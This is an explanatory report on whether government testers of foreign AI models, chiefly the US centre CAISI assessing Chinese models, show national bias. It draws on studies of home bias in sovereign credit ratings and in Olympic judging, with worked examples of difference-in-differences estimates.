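# National bias in government evaluations of foreign AI models: how to detect it and correct it

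## Who tests foreign AI models, and what would count as national bias

Several governments run or fund bodies that test artificial intelligence models, the trained systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that every model attempts. Governments have tested more foreign models since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and the most prominent cases are American tests of Chinese models. Officials and legislators use the results to argue about which models companies and agencies should buy, avoid or ban.

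A government tester may have reasons to prefer its own country's AI models, much as an Olympic judge may have reasons to prefer a compatriot. Whether testers act on those reasons is an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret without knowing who the testers are and what would count as favouritism.

### The testers

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests foreign AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Department of Commerce. In 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), adopting President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence." Its work on Chinese models still usually goes by the older name. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes a research unit that reports directly to the NIST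 director and employs only US citizens. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

CAISI tests both domestic and foreign models, but on different terms. American developers take part voluntarily, and NIST has announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. Chinese developers have no such arrangement, but many of their models are open-weight, so CAISI can download the parameters and run the models without asking, as anyone can. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models released by August 2026 (CNAS, 2026).

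People disagree about how independent the centre is from politics. It lost two directors in 2026. The White House fired one in April, within days of his appointment, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's own director took over as acting head, and that an official described Fall's appointment as temporary from the start. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics of that arrangement fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the American AI industry, while others expect it to bring the centre more influence and money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish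 the centre in law. Without such a law, the executive branch can reshape the centre as it chooses.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body founded in 2023. The Associated Press comparison implies that the government gives it roughly $80 million a year. Daniel Remler, who led AI diplomacy at the US State Department, wrote in Just Security in August 2026 that the institute's publications had covered only American systems until that year. In July 2026 it assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, jointly with CAISI. Since most leading models come from American or Chinese companies, UK AISI spends most of its effort on foreign products and has less domestic industry to favour. It isn't perfectly neutral, though, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Britain is an American ally.

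China spreads the work over several institutions. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the industry ministry, and its tests mainly serve the domestic market. It has close ties to the state. The four people who wrote its 2025 report on AI safety came from CAICT itself, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT also maintains an AI Safety Benchmark. The first edition, in April 2024, covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power", while the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

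The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) and Shanghai AI Laboratory are backed by their city governments. Both have published tests that include American and Chinese models. The Shanghai laboratory also builds its own models, the Intern series, so it can be testing models that compete with its own.

### The American mandate and its uses

Members of both parties pushed for American testing to focus on China. In May 2025 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China (2025) urged the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to expand the role of CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and cited DeepSeek's R1 as a warning. Two months later the White House published its AI Action Plan. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

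The plan's chapter on innovation gives CAISI the task of studying leading Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and of publishing the evaluations "as appropriate". The chapter on diplomacy and security adds the tasks of looking for "malign foreign influence" and for security holes in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden triggers that make a system misbehave). It also includes assessing what American and adversary systems can do, how widely foreign systems have spread, and how the international competition stands.

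The same plan also makes it national policy to spread American AI around the world. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, lists evaluating foreign systems alongside ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The plan also treats political slant unevenly. It relies on federal purchasing rules to make American models free of ideological bias, while Chinese models get published evaluations. All of this establishes a motive for bias, but it doesn't show that any score is wrong.

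The words "as appropriate" give officials a lot of discretion. Remler recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat inside the Commerce Department for months because its leadership could not decide what to do with them. In August 2026 the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained to the department that results were no longer coming out (Khanna 2026). The delay over R1 looks more like indecision than strategy, and withholding results doesn't obviously favor any country. A government hardly helps its own side by holding back an unflattering report on a Chinese model.

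A recent example from Congress illustrates the effects of making these verdicts public. In *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), published on 20 November, the House Select Committee on China announced the outcome of a joint investigation with the House homeland security committee into American companies that build Chinese open-weight models into their products. Over seven months, the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor.

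In the foreword to the report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the two chairmen cite NIST's finding that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu was the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. They also cite an American developer's statement that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model whose makers had judged it too dangerous for general release. The chairmen conclude that Chinese models no longer trail by a safe six months in cybersecurity. NIST's contribution is brief but helps the argument because NIST, unlike the American developer, doesn't compete with Zhipu. Much of the rest of the case concerns low prices, state subsidy and the copying of American models' outputs, and doesn't depend on CAISI's tests.

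The committees made twelve recommendations, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. These include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and evaluating Chinese models systematically. The chairmen cite the precedent of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telecoms equipment that Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. An evaluation can therefore contribute to a decision to exclude a product from a market.

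The finding about Zhipu is one of strength, but a year earlier Lutnick had drawn a similar lesson from a finding of weakness. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the press release for the first big American comparison, he described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind" and took this as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The two positions are compatible, because a model can be poor at resisting attacks and good at carrying them out, and Chinese models improved in the meantime. But they make bias harder to detect, because an official who wanted Chinese models off the market could welcome both a low score for usefulness and a high score for danger.

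### What home bias is, and three things that look like it

Home bias here means scoring a home-country subject more favourably, relative to foreign subjects, than its quality justifies. The more favourable score is sometimes the lower one. On a test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks, for example, a biased American evaluator would presumably exaggerate the Chinese model's score, because a high score is unfavourable.

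The comparison with quality is the hard part of the definition. If American models are better than Chinese ones at some task, a fair test by an American evaluator will show them ahead. A biased test would also show them ahead, so the lead alone isn't enough to establish whether the evaluator is biased. That requires some other measure of true quality, such as the judgement of an evaluator with no stake in the result.

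Evaluators can also disagree about what counts as quality. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far. A chatbot that declines to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square behaves well under those rules but fails a test for censorship under the American Action Plan. Each evaluator may record the answer correctly and apply its own standard equally to domestic and foreign models. Calling this home bias would hide the conflict of values between them. The two can be hard to separate, however, since an evaluator could choose a standard precisely because its home models meet it.

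Some testers are hard on every model. This is easier to deal with, because a penalty that falls equally on all models doesn't change the differences between their scores. In the CAICT hallucination results that ChinAI reproduced, for example, all fifteen models made things up more than 10 percent of the time, which could reflect either bad models or a demanding test.

### Where bias can enter a test

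An AI evaluation involves far more decisions than a mark out of ten, and a preference for the home side can slip in at five points:

1. Choice of benchmarks. An evaluator that tests for censorship only on subjects sensitive in Beijing will find more of it in Chinese models.
2. Choice of comparison models. CAISI set DeepSeek against models from OpenAI and Anthropic and left out xAI's Grok, an American model with a record, as MeriTalk pointed out, of producing misinformation and hateful language.
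3. Elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, settings and computing budget used to draw out a model's best performance. A tester might let the home model reason at length and run the foreign one on its default settings.
4. Grading. A grader who knows that a half-right answer came from a home model may give it the benefit of the doubt.
5. Reporting of results. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", while CAISI's own report on the same tests warned that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model".

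The two real cases in this list are weaker evidence than they may appear. Leaving out Grok would matter little to a claim about the best American model, but more to a claim about American models in general. Lutnick's sentence overstated the result, as CAISI's disclaimer shows. That doesn't affect the measurements, but it does mislead people who read only the announcement.

Home bias doesn't require anyone to cheat. Engineers who have worked with an American developer before a release will know which settings suit its models, but no one from the Chinese company is there to explain which settings suit its own. A small team in a hurry will use the benchmarks it already has. It may also double-check results that surprise it but report expected ones without a second check. The definition of home bias concerns only scores, so these habits count as bias if they skew the scores.

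### How two judges can reveal what one cannot

Researchers who study favouritism in sport and finance have a standard way to remove quality and severity from the comparison. It needs at least two judges from different countries who score the same performances. Here are some invented marks from a skating event:

| | Canadian skater | Italian skater | Canadian's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian judge | 9.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
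| Italian judge | 8.0 | 7.6 | 0.4 |

The Canadian judge puts the Canadian ahead by a full point. On its own, that could look like favouritism, but the Italian judge also puts the Canadian first, so at least part of the lead may be deserved. The Italian judge is also stricter, with an average mark of 7.8 against the Canadian judge's 8.5.

Subtracting one lead from the other gives 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. This is a difference-in-differences, a comparison of two gaps that cancels whatever they share. Each judge's severity lowers both skaters' marks equally, so it cancels when that judge's lead is calculated. Subtracting the leads then removes the true difference between the skaters, since both judges watched the same skating. The remaining 0.6 points are disagreement along national lines.

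The 0.6 is the sum of the two judges' biases. If both favour their compatriots equally, each adds 0.3 and the Canadian deserved to win by 0.7. The marks fit just as well if either judge adds 0.6 and the other is unbiased. A third judge from a neutral country could help to decide between these explanations. The Italian judge ranked the foreign skater first but may still have been biased. Similarly, ranking a foreign model first doesn't prove that an evaluator is fair.

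With many judges and many athletes, researchers get the same result from a regression with fixed effects, which are terms that account for everything constant about one judge or one subject. The regression estimates one number for each judge's general leniency and one for each performance's general quality. Researchers then check whether marks are higher than those two numbers predict when the judge and athlete represent the same country.

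The method can't distinguish national bias from a difference in taste. If Canadian judges prize jumps, Italian judges prize artistry, and each country trains its skaters accordingly, the sum will be positive even if no judge considers nationality. The Tiananmen example has the same problem. If an American and a Chinese evaluator each applied their own rules on political speech, the difference-in-differences would be large, but the totals wouldn't show whether they were favouring their own companies or following their own rules. Finding out would require comparing their scores on tasks where both sides agree on the right answer, such as whether a piece of code runs.

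## Credit rating agencies and their home countries

Governments borrow by selling bonds, and credit rating agencies grade how likely each government is to repay. The grades run from AAA, for the safest borrowers, down to C or D, for those in default or close to it. The agencies are based in a handful of countries and grade their home governments as well as foreign ones. Politicians have long called the grades unfair. José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission, accused the agencies of bias on European matters, and Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made similar complaints.

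Fuchs and Gehring (2017), in *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings*, tested unusually broadly whether rating agencies favor their home countries. Most earlier research had looked only at the three big American agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, so it could not compare them with agencies from other countries. Fuchs and Gehring added Dagong from China, JCR and R&I from Japan, Feri from Germany, DBRS from Canada and Capital Intelligence from Cyprus, for a total of nine agencies in six countries. Their monthly data cover up to 143 rated states from January 1990 to June 2013.

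The study converts letter ratings to a 21-point scale, where AAA is 21, AA+ is 20 and so on down to 1 for C and D. Each step is called a notch. An agency's home is the country where it has its headquarters. This is mostly straightforward, but a French company owned all of Fitch until 2006, and a Kuwaiti company and three individuals own Capital Intelligence. The study therefore also tests a definition of home based on ownership.

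In June 2013 all six headquarters countries had better average grades from their own agencies than from foreign ones:

| | Home agencies | Other agencies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 21.0 | 20.7 | 0.3 |
| China | 21.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| Cyprus | 7.0 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 20.9 | 0.1 |
| Japan | 20.5 | 17.4 | 3.1 |
| United States | 20.7 | 19.8 | 0.9 |

Japan has the widest gap between home and foreign ratings. In an earlier version of the study, Fuchs and Gehring (2013) reported that the American agencies rated Japan AA− or lower, Feri AA− and Dagong only A. The Japanese agency JCR had always rated it AAA.

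Dagong and Moody's ranked China and the United States in opposite orders. Dagong gave China AAA and the United States an A, five notches lower, while Moody's gave the United States its top grade and China a lower one. Leniency toward every country could explain the earlier gaps but can't explain this reversal, which could still come from an honest disagreement about creditworthiness.

### Measuring the home effect

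Fuchs and Gehring start from a regression of this form:

rating = β × home + economic and political conditions + agency effect + month effect + error

"Home" is 1 when an agency rates its own country and 0 otherwise, so β is the number of notches that agencies add, on average, for their own countries. The agency effect accounts for differences in leniency between agencies, and the month effect accounts for anything that moved all ratings at once. The conditions are about twenty measures that should affect repayment, including income per head, growth, inflation, government debt, past defaults, the rule of law and armed conflict. Without the home variable, the model explains 86 percent of the variation in ratings.

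The model's estimate of β is 0.95 notches (p = 0.019), which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.7 notches by the usual approximation. For the period from September 2008, when Lehman Brothers collapsed, the estimate rises to 1.7 notches.

If the list of conditions is incomplete, fair ratings can look like favouritism. The United States, for example, issues the world's main reserve currency, which makes it a safer borrower than its debts and deficits suggest. If the list leaves that out, β will include its effect. Fuchs and Gehring therefore added a fixed effect for each rated country, and then a separate one for each country in each year.

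The last version uses only disagreements between agencies about the same country in the same year, as in the comparison of the two skating judges. β falls to 0.70, with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.1. This is the study's most convincing number, because it doesn't depend on an accurate measure of creditworthiness. But it doesn't identify which agency is biased, since hostility towards the United States at Dagong would raise β just as favouritism at Moody's would.

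### What a notch is worth

*Sovereign Ratings and Risk Pricing, Agency Divergences in the European Union* (Afonso, Alves and colleagues, 2026) estimates what ratings are worth to borrowers. It uses economic and fiscal data on the 27 EU members from 1995 to 2024 to predict each country's rating, and treats any difference between the actual and predicted ratings as the agency's judgement. In the euro area, a rating one notch higher was associated with interest rates about half a percentage point lower relative to German bonds, whether the notch came from the data or from the agency's judgement.

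On €100 billion of debt, half a percentage point of interest is €500 million a year. If half a point per notch also applied to home bias, 0.70 notches would be worth about a third of a percentage point. This is only a rough estimate, since investors may have lent at lower rates because they saw the same good signs as the agency. The association was also stronger for heavily indebted countries, and the euro-area result may not apply to Japan or the United States.

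A one-notch difference matters far more when it puts a government below BBB−, the lowest "investment grade" rating, because many international funds may not buy bonds rated below that. *Are the Credit Rating Agencies Biased Against MENA Countries?* (Yalta and Yalta, 2018) cites a World Bank paper which found that falling below investment grade raised the interest rate on a government's short-term debt by 1.38 percentage points on average.

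### Why agencies might favour their own country

To find out why the home effect exists, Fuchs and Gehring looked at how agencies rate foreign countries that resemble their home country or matter to it. If Dagong favours China because it is familiar, it should also give higher ratings to other familiar countries. The table gives the estimated effects in notches, with p-values in brackets.

| | Basic model | With country effects | With country-year effects |
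|---|---|---|---|
| Home country | 0.95 (0.019) | 0.68 (0.003) | 0.70 (0.001) |
| Same official language | 0.74 (0.001) | 0.10 (0.686) | 0.15 (0.569) |
| Linguistic distance, per point | −0.021 (<0.001) | −0.008 (0.010) | −0.011 (0.001) |
| Home banks' exposure, per percentage point | 0.038 (0.072) | 0.112 (0.022) | 0.023 (0.100) |
| Agreement in UN votes, per point | 0.005 (0.360) | −0.003 (0.848) | 0.006 (0.623) |

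Bank exposure and UN votes change over time, so the last two columns can use even stricter fixed effects, one for each pairing of agency and country.

Language is the explanation with the strongest support. Linguistic distance is measured on a scale up to 100, using the family trees of languages. The United States is 79 points from the Netherlands and 99 from China. In the years after Lehman's collapse, an extra 20 points of distance went with a rating about half a notch lower, or closer to a fifth of a notch in the strictest model reported. Ethnic and racial distance, measured separately, had no effect, which counts against plain prejudice as the explanation.

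When Fuchs and Gehring added both language measures to the basic model with the home variable, the home effect fell from 0.95 to −0.09 and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that cultural closeness is the main reason agencies treat their own countries differently. The result deserves less weight than they give it, because an agency's own country is almost always among the closest to it in language, so the language measures partly overlap with the home variable. With so few home countries, the regression cannot easily separate a preference for the home country from a preference for countries with a similar language.

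A more innocent explanation is that agencies know more about places close to them, but several tests together make this unlikely. If it were true, an agency that knew little about a distant country would face a wider range of possible outcomes, including default, and might mark the country down to be safe. The home rating would then be better informed rather than inflated. But home agencies were no quicker than foreign ones to change their ratings when a country's prospects changed, and seemed if anything slower. Having an office in the rated country didn't reduce the language penalty at any of the four agencies tested. Controlling for how much economic information governments publish didn't reduce it either. The paper acknowledges that none of these tests captures private knowledge.

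Fuchs and Gehring favor trust as the explanation for the language effect. Their evidence comes from Feri alone, because surveys of trust between nations cover few countries. Feri gave better ratings to countries whose people Germans trusted more, and the language effect was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for trust. But the effect shrank only from −0.020 to −0.015, while the number of observations fell by almost three quarters. A smaller sample makes any effect less significant, so trust may explain less than this result suggests.

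Geopolitical ties explained the ratings poorly. Countries that voted with an agency's home government at the United Nations got better ratings from that agency after September 2008, but not over the whole period studied. The effect of American military aid on the American agencies' ratings was similarly unreliable.

These tests concern allies, but a government that pressured an agency over its own rating would raise β itself. The study mentions two suspicious episodes. In 2012 the small American agency Egan-Jones downgraded the United States, and two weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, brought a case against it over alleged misstatements in an old application. S&P claimed that a $5 billion government lawsuit was retaliation for its 2011 downgrade of the country. Neither episode proves that pressure changed a rating, and S&P had already gone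 ahead with its downgrade.

The evidence for an effect of bank exposure is stronger. Agencies gave higher ratings to countries where their home country's banks had a lot of money at risk, even after controlling for language. The effect is small. Ireland made up 5.5 percent of German banks' foreign exposure in January 2009, which would have raised its rating from a German agency by about a quarter of a notch. Exposure data were not available for China or Cyprus, and the effect is barely statistically significant in the strictest model. A country's importance as an export market made no clear difference.

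### How far to trust the estimate

The basic model uses roughly 75,000 monthly ratings, but only nine pairs of agency and country are informative about β, because each agency has one home. Ratings also change slowly, so another month of JCR giving Japan AAA adds almost no information. Fuchs and Gehring allow for this repetition when they calculate uncertainty, but the standard correction tends to understate uncertainty when so few countries have their own agency. The real margin of error is therefore probably wider than the p-values imply.

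A single agency could also produce an average like this. Separate regressions for each agency showed a significant home bonus at Capital Intelligence, Dagong, Fitch and R&I, and a borderline significant one at S&P. But an ordinary regression can miss a bonus when the home country is at the top of the scale. Feri always gave Germany AAA, which is the maximum score of 21, but the standards it applied to other countries predicted a score above 21, so the regression treated Germany as underrated. With ordered probit, a model for ranked categories, the bonus was significant for Feri, JCR, Moody's, S&P and again Fitch.

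Only DBRS shows no home bonus under either method, so it is unlikely that a single agency produced the result. The evidence against Feri is thin, though. If a country deserves AAA and gets it every month, there is no way to tell from its grades whether the agency would have overrated it had it deserved less. JCR rated Japan higher than the other agencies did, but those ratings were not clearly out of line with how it rated other countries.

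Agencies treated government debt and current account deficits as less damaging in their home country than abroad. This could be favouritism, or it could be sound judgement, since Japan and the United States may be able to carry more debt than most countries. The main findings held after accounting for which agencies rate which countries, and whether a government had asked for its rating didn't matter either.

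### Later studies

Yalta and Yalta studied ratings of 99 countries as of September 2017. They estimated that the United States was rated 5.4 to 7.3 notches higher than its figures justified, and called this a strong home bias. The estimate is eight to ten times the size of Fuchs and Gehring's strictest one, and it isn't credible as a measure of favouritism. The data included only the three American agencies, so the estimate can't separate favouritism from everything else that is unusual about the United States. Yalta and Yalta accept that the size of the American economy and the country's control of the dollar could explain the gap.

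They also found that countries with American troops got ratings about three notches higher, and thought this harder to justify. But 94 percent of the countries in their sample hosted American military personnel, so the estimate depends on the six that didn't.

More usefully, they also show how bias can appear by accident. When they removed government effectiveness from their estimate of the rating each country deserved, the agencies seemed much harsher towards sub-Saharan Africa, Central and South Asia and several former communist countries, even though the actual ratings were the same.

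Bartels (2019), in *Why rating agencies disagree on sovereign ratings*, contradicts Fuchs and Gehring more directly. Bartels compared Feri with the three American agencies and attributed their disagreements to uncertainty and different methods rather than home bias. The conflict is smaller than it looks because the four agencies come from only two countries, both with grades at or near the maximum, so home bias would be hard to detect.

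Feri is also a partial counterexample to the idea that agencies are more lenient toward countries close to them. Bartels and Weder di Mauro (2013) found that it rated European countries more harshly than its American competitors did before the financial crisis, and downgraded them faster during it. This may be because Feri is paid by subscribers, and investors presumably want early warning of trouble, whereas the big three are paid by the borrowers they rate.

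None of these studies repeats the comparison of nine agencies. A home bonus of around two thirds of a notch remains a reasonable estimate. The evidence that the bonus exists is stronger than the evidence for any particular cause.

### What carries over to AI testing

Fuchs and Gehring could work around the problem of measuring quality because several agencies rated the same countries on nearly the same scale. Government testers of AI have no common scale like AAA to D, and there are fewer of them than rating agencies. Even if every tester scored every model, the data would contain only a handful of pairings between a tester and its own country's models. A moderate bias could easily go unnoticed, and one tester with unusual scores could make it seem that testers in general are biased.

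The criteria are open to dispute in both credit rating and AI evaluation. At rating agencies, analysts propose a grade based on a set of indicators, and a committee can then assign a different one. Fuchs and Gehring recommend that agencies publish when and why committees do this, and that regulators who rely on ratings require more than one, ideally from different countries. AI testers have similar room for judgement, and the language results suggest that familiarity alone could bias it.

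The weak results for geopolitics offer only limited reassurance about AI evaluations, because the nine agencies were private companies with customers and a reputation to protect. This included Dagong, whose owner had once worked for the Chinese government. Governments could put pressure on the agencies through licences and lawsuits, but they have direct authority over AI evaluators such as CAISI, whose leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary, and CAICT, which belongs to a ministry. These state bodies could respond to political interests much more strongly than the rating agencies did.

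Government defaults also give investors an independent check on credit ratings. If an agency keeps giving good grades to governments that then fail to pay, investors will notice. This check works poorly for the richest countries, which hardly ever default, so an inflated AAA could last for decades. Forecasts about how dangerous an AI model is may take just as long to check. Claims about what a model can do are easier to check, at least when the model is open-weight and the questions are public, because a sceptic can rerun the test within days.

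## National favouritism among Olympic judges, and what reforms did to it

Judged sports allow a cleaner test of national favouritism than credit ratings do. Five judges watch the same ski jump from the same tower, so researchers can compare their marks directly, as with the Canadian and Italian skating judges.

Sport also supplies far more data. Fuchs and Gehring had nine pairings of a rating agency with its home country. *Taste or Strategy?* (Liu and Shen, 2026) covers 206,983 scores that 620 figure skating judges from 59 national federations gave over ten seasons. With that many judges, a single unusual judge can't account for the average bias.

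Sports use different scoring scales, so researchers usually express the bias as a percentage of the within-performance standard deviation, which measures how much judges typically disagree about a single performance. A bias of 50 percent means that judges favour compatriots by half that amount.

### Ski jumping and figure skating

Much of the later research builds on Zitzewitz's *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), which compared two Olympic sports. Ski jumping judges mark only the style of a jump, because instruments measure its length. Figure skating judges have much more influence over the result. In both sports, judges gave athletes from their own country higher marks than the other judges did.

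The size of the bias seemed to depend on what a judge could gain from it and how easily it could go unnoticed. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025), a review of the field, reports that ski jumping judges were more biased at prestigious competitions and at decisive moments, but figure skating judges were less biased at the biggest events, perhaps because more people were watching. It also reports more bias where marking was more subjective, as in ice dance, which has fewer compulsory deductions for falls, and in marks for artistic impression rather than technical merit.

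The pattern for subjectivity is ambiguous, because a vague standard gives dishonest judges more room to cheat and honest judges more room to differ. The pattern for stakes hasn't held up well. Braeunig lists seven studies that found no increase in bias when more was at stake, and notes that many papers on either side compared two estimates without testing whether the difference could be due to chance.

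Zitzewitz found that when one ski jumping judge shared a jumper's nationality, the other four marked that jumper very slightly lower. Their reductions cancelled the compatriot's generosity, so the jumper ended up no better or worse off (Zitzewitz 2014, *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*). In figure skating, by contrast, he found that the other judges gave higher marks too. Those marks accounted for most of the benefit of having a compatriot on the panel, and skaters gained even from compatriots who were judging other events.

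Zitzewitz interpreted this as vote trading, in which judges agree to support each other's athletes. Figure skating had a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, where a French judge in the pairs event admitted colluding with a Russian judge and later retracted the admission. Braeunig notes that a later analysis of the scores found no direct evidence of misconduct by the French judge.

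The statistical evidence for vote trading is weaker than the evidence for simple favouritism, because researchers can measure favouritism by comparing judges who watched the same performance. To measure trading, they have to compare a skater's marks across different performances, some with a compatriot on the panel and some without. Skaters from strong federations may have compatriots on the panel more often and also skate better, which could be mistaken for trading.

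The evidence that skating judges favour skaters from their colleagues' countries became much weaker when Liu and Shen accounted for start position, earlier results at world championships and choreographer. They also point out that a judge who favoured those skaters out of courtesy to a colleague would look the same as one who had made a deal.

The offsetting in ski jumping is uncertain too. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski studied the sport again for 2010 to 2017 and found no significant difference in marks for jumpers who had a compatriot on the panel, according to their abstract as reproduced in the University of Tübingen's *International media features study on professional ski jumping*. Dressage looks more like figure skating. In *Competing Identities*, Sandberg (2018) found that judges favoured both riders of their own nationality and riders of another judge's nationality. The latter could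 be collusion, but judges may simply not want to stand out from their colleagues.

### How large the bias is, and where it is missing

Braeunig found 34 studies that tested whether judges favour compatriots, and 28 reported at least some sign of it. Half of the 34 didn't account for how lenient each judge was in general, so they could miss favouritism by a strict judge, whose raised marks for compatriots can look average. All twelve studies that used regressions to account for leniency found favouritism in at least one sport. The estimates that Braeunig could convert to common units ranged from 13 to 50 percent of the standard deviation of judges' marks for the same performance.

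Averages like these don't show the large differences between countries. The ski jumping study by Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski used 76,775 marks from 203 competitions, and Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations* gives its results by nationality. Russian judges gave compatriots 0.22 points more than the other judges gave for a similar jump, while judges typically disagreed about a jump by 0.3 points. Marks come in half points, so 0.22 equals an extra half point on a little under half of all jumps. French, Czech and Polish judges also favoured compatriots significantly, but Norwegian and Finnish judges didn't.

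The 0.22 is therefore close to the worst case. *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias* (Scholten et al., 2018) puts the average bias in ski jumping at about 0.07 points, which it calls rather small. Jumping in front of a home crowd had about the same effect. A bias of 0.07 points is roughly 23 percent of a typical disagreement of 0.3 points, although the two studies cover different data.

Bias was greater among judges from countries that score badly on the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt experts and business people think they are. It was smaller among younger judges. Neither result identifies a cause. Younger judges, for example, may have grown up with a more international idea of good style, or they may be more careful because they have careers to protect.

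Gymnastics provides the clearest cases of judging without significant national bias. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) covers 21 international competitions, including the 2016 Olympics. Judges in acrobatic gymnastics and trampoline showed no significant favouritism, but those in men's artistic gymnastics favoured compatriots by 43 percent of the normal judging error. For the top eight in finals, the figure was about two thirds.

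The bias in points hardly grows in finals, although Heiniger and Mercier conclude that judges "bend the rules further when it counts". Judges agree more closely about excellent routines than about mediocre ones, so the same bias in points is a larger share of their normal error. For a routine worth 9.0 out of 10, the normal error is 0.15 points, and a bias of 43 percent of that adds about 0.06. For a finalist worth 9.5, the normal error is 0.09 points, and a bias of two thirds of that also adds 0.06. An extra 0.06 points is more likely to decide a medal in a final, though, because the scores are closer together.

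Heiniger and Mercier found only one artistic gymnastics final, in 2013, where national bias had changed who was on the podium. They attribute the rarity of such cases to the gymnastics federation, which tries to keep judges from the finalists' countries off the panels and discards extreme marks.

The table collects the estimates that researchers have expressed in comparable units, or that their figures allow one to calculate.

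| Sport | Extra marks for compatriots, as a share of normal disagreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ski jumping, Russian judges only | 73% | Science Norway |
| Figure skating | 47% | Krumer and colleagues |
| Men's artistic gymnastics | 43% | Heiniger and Mercier |
| Aerobic gymnastics | 25% | Heiniger and Mercier |
| Dressage | 24% | Krumer and colleagues |
| Acrobatic gymnastics | 4% (not significant) | Heiniger and Mercier |

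The German agency Feri gave higher credit ratings to countries whose people Germans trusted more. But in dressage, Sandberg found no link between judges' national bias and either trust or a history of conflict between countries. The judges did favour both horses and riders from their own countries.

### Favouritism or shared taste

None of these estimates can rule out shared national taste as an explanation, since a country's judges and athletes often learn from the same teachers. Judges also see their compatriots perform more often, and experiments in gymnastics suggest that familiarity alone can raise marks.

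Liu and Shen tested for more deliberate favouritism using competitions where the organisers draw the start order for the first of the two programmes at random. Neither a judge's taste nor her familiarity with a skater should depend on that draw. Yet judges gave their compatriots a bigger bonus when the draw put them early in the order than when it put them late.

Liu and Shen explain this as strategy. A judge who scores a compatriot who skates early doesn't know how well the others will do, so she adds a generous bonus in case it's needed. By the end of the event, she knows whether a bonus could change the placings and how large it would have to be. If taste and familiarity account for no more than the bonus given to the last skater, at least a fifth of the average bonus must come from something else.

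That also means up to four fifths of it could be innocent. Even the remaining fifth might not be strategic. Early in an event, a judge has few other performances to compare with and might rely more on what she already knows about a compatriot, which would produce the same decline.

Judges' treatment of their compatriots' rivals is harder to explain innocently. Liu and Shen found that judges gave lower marks to skaters who performed after the judge's compatriot, but only while the compatriot was still in contention. A taste for a national style wouldn't explain this, because it wouldn't disappear when the compatriot fell out of contention. In the second programme, where the leaders skate last, the penalty rose from about zero when the compatriot skated first to about half a percent of the marking scale when she skated last and was competing for a medal.

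Heiniger and Mercier found no such penalty in gymnastics. Their later work, which Braeunig reviews, did find one in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics, but it was only 5 to 7 percent of normal disagreement. Part of the difference may come from how each study defines a rival. Heiniger and Mercier used the gymnasts who finished directly above or below the compatriot. But if a judge pushes a rival down several places, that gymnast may drop out of the comparison because they no longer finish next to the compatriot. Liu and Shen avoided this by using the start order, which the judge can't influence while marking that programme.

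### Dropping the highest and lowest marks

Many sports try to limit bias by trimming, which means dropping the highest and lowest marks and averaging the rest. Its value depends on how large the bias is and how many judges share it. Here are the marks out of 100 that nine invented judges would honestly give a performance:

80, 82, 83, 84, 85, 86, 87, 88, 90

The plain average is 85. Without the 80 and the 90, the other seven marks also average 85.

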